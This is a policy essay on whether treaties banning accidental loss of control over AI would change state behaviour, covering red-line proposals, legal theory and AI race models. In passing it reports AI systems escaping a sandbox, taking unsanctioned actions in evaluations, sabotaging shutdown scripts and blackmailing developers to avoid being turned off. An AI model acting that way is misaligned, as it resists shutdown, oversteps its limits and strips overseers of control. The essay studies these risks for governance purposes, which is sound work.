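# Prohibitions on outcomes no state intends: the case of accidental loss of control over AI

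## What loss of control is and how proposals would forbid it

In debates about artificial intelligence, loss of control means that an AI system acts against the will of its operators and they cannot reliably correct or stop it. Since 2024, scientists, campaigners and some governments have asked for international rules against it. They usually propose red lines, which are limits on AI uses, behaviours or development that states agree never to cross, and they cite the treaties on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons as proof that rivals can agree on such limits. The comparison is weak in one respect, because states build chemical weapons deliberately, while no state intends to lose control of its own AI systems. Critics therefore doubt that a prohibition would change what any state does.

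### Accident, misuse and handover

A dog that slips its lead and ignores its owner's calls is out of control. An owner who sets the dog on a neighbour has not lost control of it, though the bite may be just as bad. An owner who unclips the lead and lets the dog wander has given up control on purpose.

Loss of control over AI is accidental when no person or government chose it. This distinguishes it from misuse, such as directing an AI system to help design a pathogen, and from deliberate delegation, such as a government knowingly letting an AI system decide when to launch nuclear weapons. The UN's scientific panel on AI separated misuse from other harms in June 2026, when, according to UNRIC's *From AI to 'killer robots'*, it warned of catastrophic harm that AI might do "on its own" as well as harm "due to malicious users".

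The most prominent recent definition of loss of control is stricter than the everyday one. It comes from the 2026 International AI Safety Report, a scientific assessment led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Under this definition, AI systems must "operate outside of anyone's control", and regaining control must be "either extremely costly or impossible". Gruetzemacher (2026) uses it in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* and likes that it limits attention to catastrophes, but he concedes that researchers have not settled on a definition and that others define the term more broadly.

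How a treaty defines loss of control determines what counts as a breach. In July 2026, OpenAI confirmed that one of its models had broken out of a sandbox, an isolated testing environment, and reached Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models (Stanciuc, 2026, *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI*). The same month, the UK's AI Security Institute disclosed that agents under test had taken unsanctioned action against real systems and people nineteen times in ten evaluation runs (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026, *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*). These events probably fall short of loss of control as the International AI Safety Report defines it, but a state bound by a treaty with a looser definition might already have breached it.

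Gruetzemacher reserves the word "accidental" for failures with systemic causes, such as many AI systems interacting faster than people can supervise them. He calls a failure "adversarial" when an AI system intentionally undermines human control. In a treaty between states, the governments' intentions are what count, and no government wants either kind of failure, so both are accidents in that sense. He also describes a case that borders on deliberate handover, in which people rely on AI systems for so long that they lose the skills to do without them or can no longer agree to switch them off. Nobody decides on that result, although people decide on each step that leads to it.

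### What a red line can forbid

In the World Economic Forum's *AI red lines*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell and other members of an expert council divide red lines into limits on uses and limits on behaviours. Limits on uses restrict what people may do with an AI system, such as the European Union's restrictions on AI-based video surveillance. Limits on behaviours restrict what the system itself does, whether or not anyone asked for it. For instance, an AI agent must not spy on people through their webcams, even if doing so would help it with a legitimate request. Russell and his co-authors consider behavioural limits particularly important for preventing unintended harm. They expect these limits to need different enforcement from limits on uses, because penalties after the fact are the normal remedy for misuse, while behavioural limits may call for licensing, certification or design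 requirements before deployment.

Their scheme leaves out two kinds of red line that matter for loss of control. A limit on outcomes forbids a result, whoever or whatever causes it. If the rule doesn't specify how to avoid the result, it is a bare outcome ban. A development limit forbids or caps the building of certain AI systems, whether or not they have harmed anyone.

Drafts mix these kinds of prohibition, and a single word often determines which kind a clause is. "No AI system shall copy itself" limits behaviour, but "No AI system shall be *able* to copy itself" limits development, since a developer can comply only by building the system differently or not building it.

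The council members want red lines to be clear enough to measure, obviously justified, and the same everywhere. A ban on losing control easily meets the last two criteria but does poorly on clarity, as the trouble with defining loss of control suggests. A ban on self-copying is easier to apply, because a tester can give a model the chance to copy itself and see whether it does.

Existing law mostly limits how AI is used. Schwab and colleagues examined the rules of twenty jurisdictions, including the EU, that host no developer of the most advanced models. Prohibitions there address what somebody does with an AI system nearly four times as often as what the system can do, and the researchers conclude that "enforcement waits on harm". This approach is poorly suited to accidental loss of control, because there may be no wrongful user to punish and the harm may be irreversible.

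### The Beijing statement of 2024

In March 2024, senior Chinese and Western scientists agreed on red lines for AI at a meeting in Beijing, one of a series called the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS). The resulting *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) sets five, on replication or improvement, power seeking, weapons, cyberattacks and deception. The clauses on replication, power seeking and deception bear most directly on control.

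Under the replication clause, no AI system should be "able to copy or improve itself" unless humans explicitly approve it and help. The scientists extended this to creating new systems of similar or greater ability. The word "able" makes the clause a limit on development, although it reads like a rule about behaviour. A model that could copy itself would violate it even if it never did so.

The clause on power seeking limits behaviour in the strict sense: "No AI system should take actions to unduly increase its power and influence." Its scope depends largely on the word "unduly", which the scientists did not define.

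The deception clause rules out systems able to "consistently cause its designers or regulators to misunderstand" how likely or able they are to cross the other lines. This too limits what developers may build. Without it, nobody could check compliance with the other clauses, because regulators learn little when a model that can deceive them passes a test.

The scientists named loss of control as a danger in their opening lines, but none of their five clauses forbids it directly. The clauses forbid its precursors, the capabilities and activities that come before it and that inspectors can look for earlier. The scientists also wanted governments to register AI models and training runs above certain thresholds of computing power or capability. They put the burden of proof on developers, who should "convincingly demonstrate that red lines will not be crossed" through testing, quantitative guarantees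 or mathematical proof.

### The Global Call of 2025

Eighteen months later two non-profit groups, the French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA) and The Future Society, took the idea to the United Nations. Their *Global Call for AI Red Lines* (2025), a short text, has more than 300 prominent signatories, 15 of them winners of a Nobel Prize or the Turing Award. The signatories report that many experts expect it to become "increasingly difficult to exert meaningful human control in the coming years", and they urge governments to agree on red lines that are "clear and verifiable", with strong enforcement, by the end of 2026. They do not specify which red lines, and critics have asked whether the Call therefore has any content.

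The organisers give examples in a list of questions and answers below the text, adding that the campaign endorses none of them in particular. Two concern loss of control:

- **Autonomous self-replication.** A ban on developing or deploying systems "capable of replicating or significantly improving themselves without explicit human authorization".
- **The termination principle.** A ban on developing systems that "cannot be immediately terminated if meaningful human control over them is lost".

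The organisers file both under AI behaviours, but as worded both limit development, and the self-replication clause also covers deployment. The termination principle is the odder of the two because it assumes that people may lose control and requires only that they can still switch the system off if they do. The organisers trace it to the 2018 Universal Guidelines for AI, and in another answer they describe the principle there as an obligation to shut down any AI system if people can no longer ensure control of it. That obligation applies to whoever is running the system at that point, whereas the ban on development applies much earlier, to the builder. A company could comply with the ban by building a system with a working off switch and still fail to shut the system down when it loses control.

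The list also includes a limit on use that addresses deliberate handover of control by barring states from delegating the launch of nuclear weapons to AI. The United States and China have already accepted this principle.

More detailed ideas came out of a closed meeting of 76 experts from 16 countries in London in December 2025. According to The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks*, participants discussed an outright ban on systems that update their own weights (the numbers, set in training, that determine how a model behaves) while running, which is a limit on development. They also discussed forbidding models to coordinate through hidden codes, which is a limit on behaviour. They considered denying advanced models access to the hardware that hosts them and to large financial or cloud computing services. This is closest to a limit on uses, because it restricts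 how people may deploy a system. These ideas drew notable support but no full consensus. One difficulty was that companies already use AI systems to train and improve other AI systems, so any cut-off for self-improvement would look arbitrary.

### The Call at its deadline

The organisers had outlined a route to agreement. States would endorse initial red lines at a summit in India in February 2026, and a UN dialogue in Geneva in July would produce a list of clear and verifiable ones. By the end of the year, either the General Assembly would pass a resolution inviting negotiations or a group of willing states would start talks on a binding treaty.

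António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, named red lines as one of his four priorities when he opened the Geneva meeting, but he was not referring to loss of control. *Secretary-General, at First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence, Stresses Safety, Human Rights* reports his red lines as being that AI must not entrench discrimination and that humans must make the high-stakes decisions in courts, hospitals and policing. On 7 September Volker Türk, the UN's human rights chief, urged the countries that host AI development to agree on red lines and asked "where is the action?" He came closer to addressing loss of control when, as Stanciuc reported, he called AI "too powerful" if it escapes its testing environment or blackmails developers to avoid being turned off.

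Governments came nearest to an answer two weeks later, on 21 September, when the President of the Republic of Finland published *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). "Frontier" usually refers to the most advanced systems. Leaders and ministers from 21 countries had signed the call, along with the European Commission, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*; the United States and China had not. The signatories asked for mandatory testing before release, with access for outside experts, and for governments to share reports of serious incidents. They also asked UN members to consider a new body that would set standards, verify compliance and convene states when AI capabilities cross agreed thresholds. This is more specific than anything in the Global Call's text, but asking states to consider a body falls short of launching treaty negotiations.

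The Global Call's organisers seem to have read it that way. On 24 September, they and AI Safety Connect issued the *Statement on RSI 2026* (2026), which welcomed the leaders' statement and urged governments to open negotiations "now". Its top priority was for governments to restrict recursive self-improvement (RSI), in which AI systems improve themselves, until developers can do it safely.

Two more declarations followed in November. On the 9th, the French president's office published the *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), which opens by pledging "common responsibility" for building safe and secure AI. On the 23rd, at a summit in Barbados, Guterres asked states to begin discussions on a multilateral framework for AI risks, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026). Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks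 worldwide* (2026) reports that he wanted them to develop it within a year. States will almost certainly miss the deadline, because the head of the UN was still asking them to begin discussions five weeks before it, and his own timetable runs to November 2027.

Experts' drafts mostly name the capabilities and behaviours they would forbid, while political leaders tend to name the outcome. The signatories of the September statement insisted that AI must remain under human direction and control, and Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, said that participants in her summit had urged an initiative to keep frontier models under human control.

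### Promising a result and promising care

Lawyers distinguish obligations of conduct from obligations of result. A surgeon who promises care has an obligation of conduct, which she meets if she operates as a competent surgeon would, even if the patient dies. A carrier who promises delivery has an obligation of result and breaches it if the parcel never arrives, however carefully he drove. In international law, the standard of care for judging conduct is called due diligence.

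The difference also affects when a breach can be detected. A surgeon who operates drunk has failed in her duty even if the patient recovers, whereas a carrier who drives recklessly but delivers the parcel on time has kept his promise to the customer.

Mandatory testing before release, as the leaders proposed in September, would be an obligation of conduct: an inspector could establish whether a developer had run the tests, whatever the model went on to do. A duty to keep AI under human control is on its face an obligation of result. No amount of effort would excuse a state that failed, and no amount of carelessness would put it in breach as long as nothing went wrong. As a treaty clause, with "Party" meaning a state that has joined the treaty, the bare outcome ban takes nine words:

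> No Party shall lose control of an AI system.

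## The objection that a ban on an unwanted outcome changes nothing

A critic could say of this nine-word clause that every government would sign it and none would then do anything differently. The argument has four steps:

1. A rule constrains a state only if it changes something the state chooses to do.
2. No state chooses to lose control of its AI systems.
3. Every state already has its own reasons to avoid losing control.
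4. So a rule against losing control changes no state's choices, and constrains nobody.

This argument does not apply to the ban on chemical weapons, which requires governments to give up something that some of them want. A state that lost control of AI would probably be among the first to suffer, whereas a state that pollutes a river just before it crosses the border passes most of the harm to its neighbour.

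Supporters of a ban accept much of this objection. The organisers of the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* think red lines are feasible because rival governments "share a common interest in avoiding disasters that would transcend their borders". *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, goes further, arguing that a country that seriously understood the danger of superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) would have no incentive to rush ahead. A critic can argue that this same common interest makes an agreement pointless.

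### The comparison with banning accidents

Suppose a parliament passed a law that said only "No driver shall have an accident." Drivers already want to avoid accidents, since they could be hurt themselves, so the law would not change what any of them intends to do. A speed limit can change how they drive, because drivers choose their speed and the police can measure it before anyone gets hurt.

The comparison is persuasive because a crash, like a loss of control, usually results from many smaller decisions, none of which is a decision to crash. A ban on the result doesn't tell anyone which of those decisions to change. The comparison is weaker because legal systems don't forbid accidents but make careless drivers pay for them, and sometimes send those drivers to prison. Drivers know this while driving. A bare outcome ban has no such rules about care and payment.

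Supporters of red lines also cite accidents. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, a post on the OECD's AI policy site, likens limits on AI behaviour to the safeguards that prevent nuclear meltdowns and plane crashes. Engineers put those safeguards in place before the reactor starts or the plane takes off, and the post likewise proposes that developers demonstrate in advance that their systems will comply. The analogy is a good argument for requiring precautions, but it doesn't support a rule that only bans meltdowns.

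People who compare a ban on losing control of AI to a ban on accidents may mean that the ban is redundant, that states have no intention for it to deter, that it takes effect too late, or that it is too vague to break. Different evidence is relevant to each complaint. The last two are also hard to reconcile, because if nobody can tell when a state has broken the ban, nobody can say that it takes effect too late.

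### Redundancy

A treaty is redundant if states would behave the same way without it. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, measure this by "depth of cooperation", or how far a treaty requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. A group of scholars known as the "managerial school" had found that states mostly keep their treaties with little enforcement. Downs and colleagues replied that most treaties are easy to keep because they require so little change.

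They illustrate this with a school board member who wants to know whether budget cuts have harmed school orchestras. She attends fifteen concerts in her district, where rehearsals have fallen by 75 percent, and fifteen in a district that made no cuts. The orchestras make about the same number of mistakes, so she concludes that rehearsals are useless. She doesn't consider that her district's orchestras may have switched to easier music.

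If the ban is redundant, every state would comply for years without trying, and we would learn nothing about the treaty from their perfect record. Downs and colleagues also give a reason to distrust treaties that need no enforcement. In their model, two countries each start with tariffs of 100 percent. The threat of two periods of retaliation can sustain a 5 percent cut, but even the threat of permanent retaliation cannot sustain a cut of much more than 37 percent. By this logic, if governments were happy to ban loss of control without inspectors or penalties, that would be some evidence that the ban required nothing of them.

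Something similar may have happened in 2024, when Joe Biden and Xi Jinping both affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. According to Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, neither country's decision to accept this constraint depended on the other doing the same, and their negotiations were about the timing and context of the announcement.

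To refute the objection, supporters would have to find a choice the ban changes, such as a government paying for tests it would otherwise have skipped. Nobody can observe such a change directly, because no such treaty exists. Downs and colleagues suggest estimating what states would do without a treaty from their behavior when they sign it or from the trend beforehand. For AI, supporters would have to ask how much care governments take now and whether a ban would give them a reason to take more.

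### Nobody to deter

Even if governments are careless today, a ban might fail because threats work by making people abandon their plans, and no government plans to lose control of AI. Criminal lawyers have debated for decades whether punishment can deter negligence. The legal scholar Jerome Hall argued that it cannot, because a person who isn't thinking about the danger isn't thinking about the penalty either.

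Brady (1972), in *Punishment for Negligence*, objects that Hall's view of deterrence is too narrow because it treats a penalty as working only when someone thinks of it just before the offence. He quotes the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart's example of a man punished for careless driving after he drove with one arm round his girlfriend, gazing into her eyes. Hart thought that the threat of punishment works here "more like a goad than a guide". The man never intended to drive badly, but next time he may remember the punishment and watch the road.

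Hart's driver is imaginary, so the example shows only that penalties could make careless people more careful. The driver also gets another chance, which a state that permanently lost control would not. But Hall's argument has a bigger weakness when applied to states, because he objected to punishing people who were unaware of a risk but accepted punishment for recklessness, which means knowingly taking a risk. After years of warnings from scientists, and with leaders and ministers from 21 countries calling for control of frontier models, governments can hardly claim they were unaware of the danger.

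A government that accidentally lost control of an AI system could say that it had thought this very unlikely. Finkelstein (2005), in *Responsibility for Unintended Consequences*, argues that people are not responsible for effects they consider highly unlikely. She is writing about blame rather than deterrence, but a government could use the same excuse and find experts to support it. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) records that some experts consider loss of control implausible while others consider it likely.

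Treaties may also influence states without threatening them. The managerial school believes that perhaps most treaty breaches are not deliberate, and blames unclear wording, governments' limited capacity and social or economic changes beyond their control. Its members recommend technical help, more openness and better ways to settle disputes. Downs and colleagues doubt that these measures would be enough for demanding treaties. But if the school is even partly right, it is normal for treaties to deal with outcomes that nobody intends.

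The objection would fail if either fear of the consequences or help and openness made governments, or the companies they regulate, more careful about harm they don't intend.

### Too late

In *The Problem with Defining an “AGI Ban” by Outcome*, Katalina Hernandez (2025), a lawyer who works on AI safety, criticises campaigners who want to ban artificial general intelligence (AGI) and define it as whatever could lead to human extinction. AGI usually means AI that matches people at most intellectual work. Hernandez argues that such a rule cannot apply until the damage is done, and that "extinction leaves no survivors to enforce it". When a reader objected that most proposed bans use limits on computing power, she conceded that her wording was too broad and said she meant the language of advocacy circles.

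Hernandez prefers laws that don't depend on the final harm or on anyone's intent. Under EU data protection law, regulators can fine a company for inadequate security whether or not anyone has deliberately breached it. American export law makes it an offence to supply restricted software without a licence, whatever the supplier's intent. Her other example, EU product liability, fits less well because a manufacturer, however careful it was, becomes liable only after a defective product has caused damage. For AGI, she wants lawmakers to ban precursors, with thresholds as exact as the 8 kilograms of plutonium that nuclear inspectors treat as a significant quantity.

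She also worries that lawmakers will copy the EU's AI Act, which bans selling and using certain systems but not building them, and relies mainly on fines for enforcement. Companies might then treat a ban on AGI as multinationals treat tax law, following its wording while defeating its purpose. She thinks society can tolerate tax rules that companies mostly avoid, but not an AGI ban that is "80% avoided".

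Her argument about timing applies better to the nine-word clause than to the definition she attacks. "Could lead to extinction" describes a risk, and a regulator could in principle forbid a risky system before it hurt anyone, though people disagree about which systems that definition covers. A ban on losing control, by contrast, is broken only once control is lost. *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (2026) describes the same problem for researchers, who can fully observe loss of control only once people can no longer reliably contain the system or shut it down. Supporters of red lines concede in the post on the OECD's site that fines and criminal penalties "cannot deter behaviours that lead to irreversible loss of human control".

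A rule that applies only after a harm has occurred can still help prevent it. The law against murder applies only after someone has died, and to the extent that it deters anyone, it does so because people expect the consequences. The objection about timing therefore works only if nobody will be left to impose consequences, or if they will be trivial compared with the disaster. This is plausible for extinction but much less so for an episode like the OpenAI sandbox escape of July 2026, because governments and courts were still there afterwards. If smaller losses of control usually come before an irreversible one, and if the ban covers them, states could enforce it while enforcement could still make a difference.

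### Too vague to break

Whether the ban covers smaller failures depends on its wording, and official definitions of loss of control differ. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) quotes the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which refers to humans "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". The International AI Safety Report's definition is narrower because it leaves out failures from which people can easily recover.

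*Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake* (Dodge and Hochberg 2026) describes an experiment that probably meets only one of the two definitions. In 2025, Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI behaviour, tested whether models would let a script shut them down. OpenAI's o3 sabotaged the script in 79 of 100 runs. When the researchers explicitly told it to allow the shutdown, it still got around the script in 7 of 100. The EU's wording arguably covers this, because the researchers could not rely on the script to stop the model, but the report's wording does not, because the test was contrived and they could always end it some other way. A country that hosted the experiment might therefore have breached a ban with the EU's wording dozens of times without ever breaching one with the report's.

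In 2025 Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, criticised the Global Call as similarly empty. He found no red line in its main text, which seemed to him to say barely more than that governments should "govern AI well". To show how little the format ruled out, he invented three terrible red lines, against AI systems that threaten a substantial share of jobs, communicate anything inaccurate or take water from communities that are short of it. He could not see what distinguished these from the examples on the campaign's website. He thought a red line needs an identifiable threshold and drastic action once someone crosses it. He also expected conflict later, when signatories discovered that they had meant to support different things.

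Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, who heads CeSIA, replied that the text was deliberately broad. He thought that negotiators should settle the wording, and that including a specific red line would probably have ended the project, since even the core team was unsure how to phrase one. He said the text was not empty, because it names risks and asks for an international agreement on them, with prohibitions and enforcement. In the discussion below the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, Segerie explained that the organisers wrote about losing meaningful human control because the word "extinction" would have kept most heads of state from signing, and because policymakers found control a more concrete idea.

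Segerie's best reply was about thresholds. Habryka saw no natural point at which self-replication becomes unacceptable, since models keep getting better at it. Segerie answered that an arbitrary line can still work. He gave the example of a rule in aviation or nuclear power that allows at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of catastrophe per year, and said he wouldn't mind if someone added or removed a zero as long as there was a number. Such a risk threshold, a stated probability of harm above which regulators forbid an activity, addresses the vagueness if somebody can estimate the probability, but it replaces the outcome ban with a different rule. A state that ran a 1 in 100 risk without causing a catastrophe would break Segerie's rule but comply with a ban on the outcome alone.

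The campaign has since become somewhat more specific. Schwab and colleagues report that its workshops converged on six domains, one of which is loss of control. But naming a domain does not define a line, which is what Habryka was asking for. Vague lines would also be easy to evade. Participants at The Future Society's London meeting expected governments and companies to cite national security and claim that superficial human oversight was enough.

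Supporters could refute the complaint by finding a wording that led inspectors from rival states, given the same facts about an incident, to agree on whether it was a breach. The post on the OECD's site suggests defining one boundary for clearly acceptable behaviour and another for clearly unacceptable behaviour, then using case studies to shrink the grey area between them. Courts routinely work with fuzzy terms, and when a court confuses murder with manslaughter, the harm is tragic but civilisation survives. Hernandez doubts that the world could tolerate such mistakes in enforcing an AGI ban.

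### Critics of AI treaties in general

Some critics would reject almost any AI treaty, including a ban on losing control. Dodge and Hochberg, for example, argue against AI arms control in general, though they do not discuss bans on accidents. They believe that China wants such agreements because it is behind and intends to cheat, while the rule of law would make the United States comply. They cite Germany's violations of the Treaty of Versailles and the Soviet record on arms control as precedents. They also consider verification nearly impossible, since the same model can write a legal brief and then a phishing campaign without any change that an inspector could see. They would instead have the United States deny its rivals advanced chips and other inputs.

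Others share parts of this view. In *The Trouble With AI Safety Treaties*, McBride and Thierer (2025) agree that states cheat when their security is at stake, and they ask who would decide what "safe" AI means. R Street Institute's *AI Dialogue with China* supports talking to China but recommends that American negotiators avoid binding commitments.

Dodge and Hochberg's objection is nearly the opposite of the redundancy complaint. They fear that a treaty would put the United States at a disadvantage, which a treaty that changed nothing could not do. Their argument about cheating also has little force against a bare outcome ban, because no government would secretly lose control of its AI to get ahead of a rival. But if a treaty also required expensive tests or limited development, a state could gain by secretly ignoring those terms. Supporters therefore face the trade-off that Downs and colleagues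 describe for treaties in general, which is that agreements that require more of states also make defection more tempting and need more enforcement.

Dodge and Hochberg draw on the strategist Colin Gray, whose book *House of Cards* comes closer to the redundancy complaint. According to LibraryCat's summary, Gray's paradox is that the more motivated nations are to fight one another, the less interested they are in arms control. The states most willing to sign a treaty are therefore the ones that need it least. The paradox is a weaker objection to a ban on losing control of AI, because even enemies have reason to want their own AI systems to obey them.

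### Not wanting an outcome and doing enough to avoid it

Better drafting might fix the problems of lateness and vagueness. The numbered argument for redundancy leaves out an assumption it needs. Its third premise is that states have reasons to avoid losing control, but the ban is redundant only if those reasons already make states do as much as the ban would. They may not, just as many people smoke despite having good reasons to avoid heart disease.

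Arms control theory grew out of doubts that states will avoid a war simply because none of them wants it. Jervis, in *Arms Control, Stability, and Causes of War*, explains that wars can occur because states fail to recognise their common interests or to act on them. Two governments that both prefer peace may still go to war if each fears that the other is about to strike first. *If Anyone Builds It* similarly predicts that countries will hold back only if they understand the threat.

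The objection therefore holds only if a state that does not intend an outcome is already doing enough to avoid it. Dodge and Hochberg unintentionally give a reason to doubt this. They warn that AI models are developing "a mind of their own" and have begun to resist being switched off, yet they still recommend "going as quickly as possible" to keep America's lead. A government that took their advice would not intend to lose control of its AI systems, but it might well be doing too little to prevent it.

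## Why a state may risk an outcome it does not want

Economists who study accidents assume that nobody wants one and ask how much people will spend on prevention. They usually conclude that people spend too little when part of the damage would fall on somebody else. A government that does not want to lose control of its AI systems also has to decide how much to spend on preventing it.

### How much care a state would choose

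Suppose a state chooses a level of care, x. Care could mean testing models for longer or training them more slowly, and it costs c(x). The state loses control with probability p(x), which falls as care rises. If that happens, the state loses h and the rest of the world loses H.

A state that counts only its own losses tries to make c(x) + p(x)h as small as possible. It adds care for as long as the next unit costs less than the expected loss it prevents, and stops where the two are equal:

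> c′(x) = −p′(x)h

Here c′(x) is the cost of one more unit of care and −p′(x) is the resulting fall in the probability. For the world as a whole, the right stopping point is where

> c′(x) = −p′(x)(h + H)

As long as each unit of care costs at least as much as the last and prevents less, the second condition requires more care than the first. The state in this model sincerely dislikes losing control, but it still takes too little care because it leaves H out of its calculation.

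A treaty can change the state's choice by making the state bear some of H, for example through strict liability (a duty to pay for harm regardless of fault). It can also change the cost of care or what the state believes about p(x). The nine-word ban does none of this unless something else attaches consequences to breaking it.

A state may have to choose between two courses of action that both carry some risk. Suppose, for illustration, that racing ahead with a new generation of AI would gain a state 5 units and raise its chance of losing control from 1 percent to 3 percent. If the harm to the state itself, h, is 100, the added risk gives it an expected loss of 2, so it races ahead for an expected net gain of 3. If the harm to the rest of the world, H, is 400, others have an expected loss of 8. The total expected loss is then 10, twice what the state gains from racing.

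| State's own loss (h) | Added risk, as the state sees it | Expected loss to the state | Gain from racing | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2% | 2 | 5 | Races |
| 1,000 | 2% | 20 | 5 | Holds back |
| 1,000 | 0.2% | 2 | 5 | Races |

If h is 1,000, the objection succeeds, because the state holds back out of self-interest and a ban would add nothing. But that depends on the state knowing how much racing adds to the risk. If it believes the increase is only 0.2 percentage points, it races again.

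With the same numbers and h set to 100, the state races whenever it thinks the added risk is below 5 percent, but the world as a whole is worse off once the added risk passes 1 percent. Between those figures, a well-informed state would knowingly run a risk that harms the world more than it benefits the state.

Rivalry can make even a state with a great deal to lose take the risk. Suppose that holding back would give a rival the lead, and that the state values preventing this at 20 units. Racing is now worth 25 units to it. The state with h at 1,000, which estimated the risk correctly and previously held back, now races.

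### Racing for a lead

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how far such a rivalry could reduce precautions. In the model, n teams race to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

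A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. When μ is high, skill matters more to winning than cutting corners does.

Armstrong and his co-authors looked for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices that no team could improve on by changing only its own. The simplest case is one in which no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning in a rival's place is worth s × e, so the cut gains it εse/μ. But the team would have won 1/n of the time anyway, and in those cases it has made disaster more likely by ε, which costs it ε/n. These balance when

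> s = μ/(en)

or at total safety if the formula gives more than 1. With two teams, full enmity and μ = 1, each team chooses s = ½ and the race ends in disaster half the time.

The teams may know more than this. If every team knows every capability, the leader's safety depends on its lead over the runner-up, Δ. The runner-up could overtake by cutting its own precautions, and it is just deterred when the leader's safety is Δ/e. At full enmity, a leader ahead by 0.2 therefore takes only 0.2 of full precautions and runs an 80 percent risk of disaster. If each team knows only its own capability, the weaker teams take more risk. The formulas in Armstrong and colleagues give these chances of disaster for four races:

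| Race | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1, μ = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, e = 1, μ = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5, μ = 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Two teams, e = 1, μ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

The race is safer when teams are less hostile to each other and when the technology rewards skill more than risk-taking. Adding teams usually makes the race more dangerous, but it can make it safer if skill matters a lot and each team knows only its own capability. The modellers were surprised to find that the race is safest when teams know neither their own capability nor their rivals', because a team has less reason to cut corners if it doesn't know that it is weak or that a rival is close behind.

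Enmity in the model cannot exceed 1, so no team ever prefers a disaster to a rival's success. The teams often cause a disaster anyway, which makes the model directly relevant to the objection.

The model is very simple, though. Each team chooses once and knows exactly how dangerous its choice is. A team can always achieve total safety at some sacrifice, which may not be true of advanced AI, and the model leaves out the interests of people outside the race. The modellers mention that the teams could agree to take more care than they do in equilibrium, but don't model such an agreement.

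Rivals may do better if they can observe and respond to each other. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can speed up, slow down or pause at any time while safety research advances at a fixed rate. Whenever the more advanced firm gets ahead of safety research, both risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. If the danger is low enough, they race. At intermediate levels they may either race or hold back, depending on what each expects of the other, and at high levels racing is no longer an equilibrium. Fudenberg and Koh think the model might also apply to competition between the United States and China.

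They also reach nearly the opposite conclusion about information. A firm that can hide new capabilities until it releases them can build a bigger lead before its rival responds, so restraint is harder to sustain. Armstrong's teams probably do worse with information because they choose only once, so they cannot reciprocate restraint. Governments make such choices repeatedly, so the later model is a better guide to their behavior on this point.

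Rivalry and harm to others usually occur together, so it is difficult to tell how much each contributes. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tries to separate them in a simulation of three labs moving from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. When the labs race, they get there in 18 months, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule that holds all three to the pace that is best for them jointly, they take 69 months, and the chance is 4.1 percent.

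By the simulation's average measure, competition for the commercial prize accounts for 65 percent of that difference in risk when racing carries a 75 percent chance of catastrophe, and 44 percent when the chance is 25 percent. The rest arises because each lab ignores the danger it creates for the others.

These shares are illustrative. Gan took the 18 months and the 75 percent from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and then set the strength of competition so that racing labs would devote half their computing power to research. Competition therefore accounts for whatever the other forces in the model do not. The common rule also maximises only the labs' own payoff, so it leaves out what the public would lose in a catastrophe.

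There is also some evidence from people. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants in a race game chose between safe and unsafe development. They responded to their opponent's last move, and those who had fallen behind were more inclined to choose the unsafe option. The researchers concluded that attitudes to risk alone could not explain the choices. The participants were not making decisions for states, and the game put no lives at risk, so the experiment is better evidence of the effect's direction than of its size.

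### Disagreement about the risk

The state in the last row of the first table races because it misjudges the risk by a factor of ten. Errors of that size are plausible. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) cites surveys of more than 2,700 AI researchers. Between 38 and 51 percent of them saw at least a 10 percent chance of a disaster such as humans permanently losing control, and the rest put the chance lower.

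Disagreement about the risk can do harm even if governments are right on average. Suppose that racing adds 2 percentage points of risk, and that five governments, each with 1,000 units to lose, honestly estimate the added risk at 0.2, 1, 2, 3 and 3.8 points, which averages to the correct figure. Racing is worthwhile only if the added risk is below 0.5 points, so four of them hold back. The fifth races, and if it loses control, everyone suffers. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, use the term "unilateralist's curse" for this situation, in which the least cautious party decides the outcome for everyone.

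Experience may not correct the mistake, because at a 3 percent risk, 97 out of 100 states that raced would see nothing go wrong and might conclude that the danger had been exaggerated. Rendall and colleagues argue that decades without a nuclear war have made governments similarly complacent, so that they behave as if deterrence will work forever.

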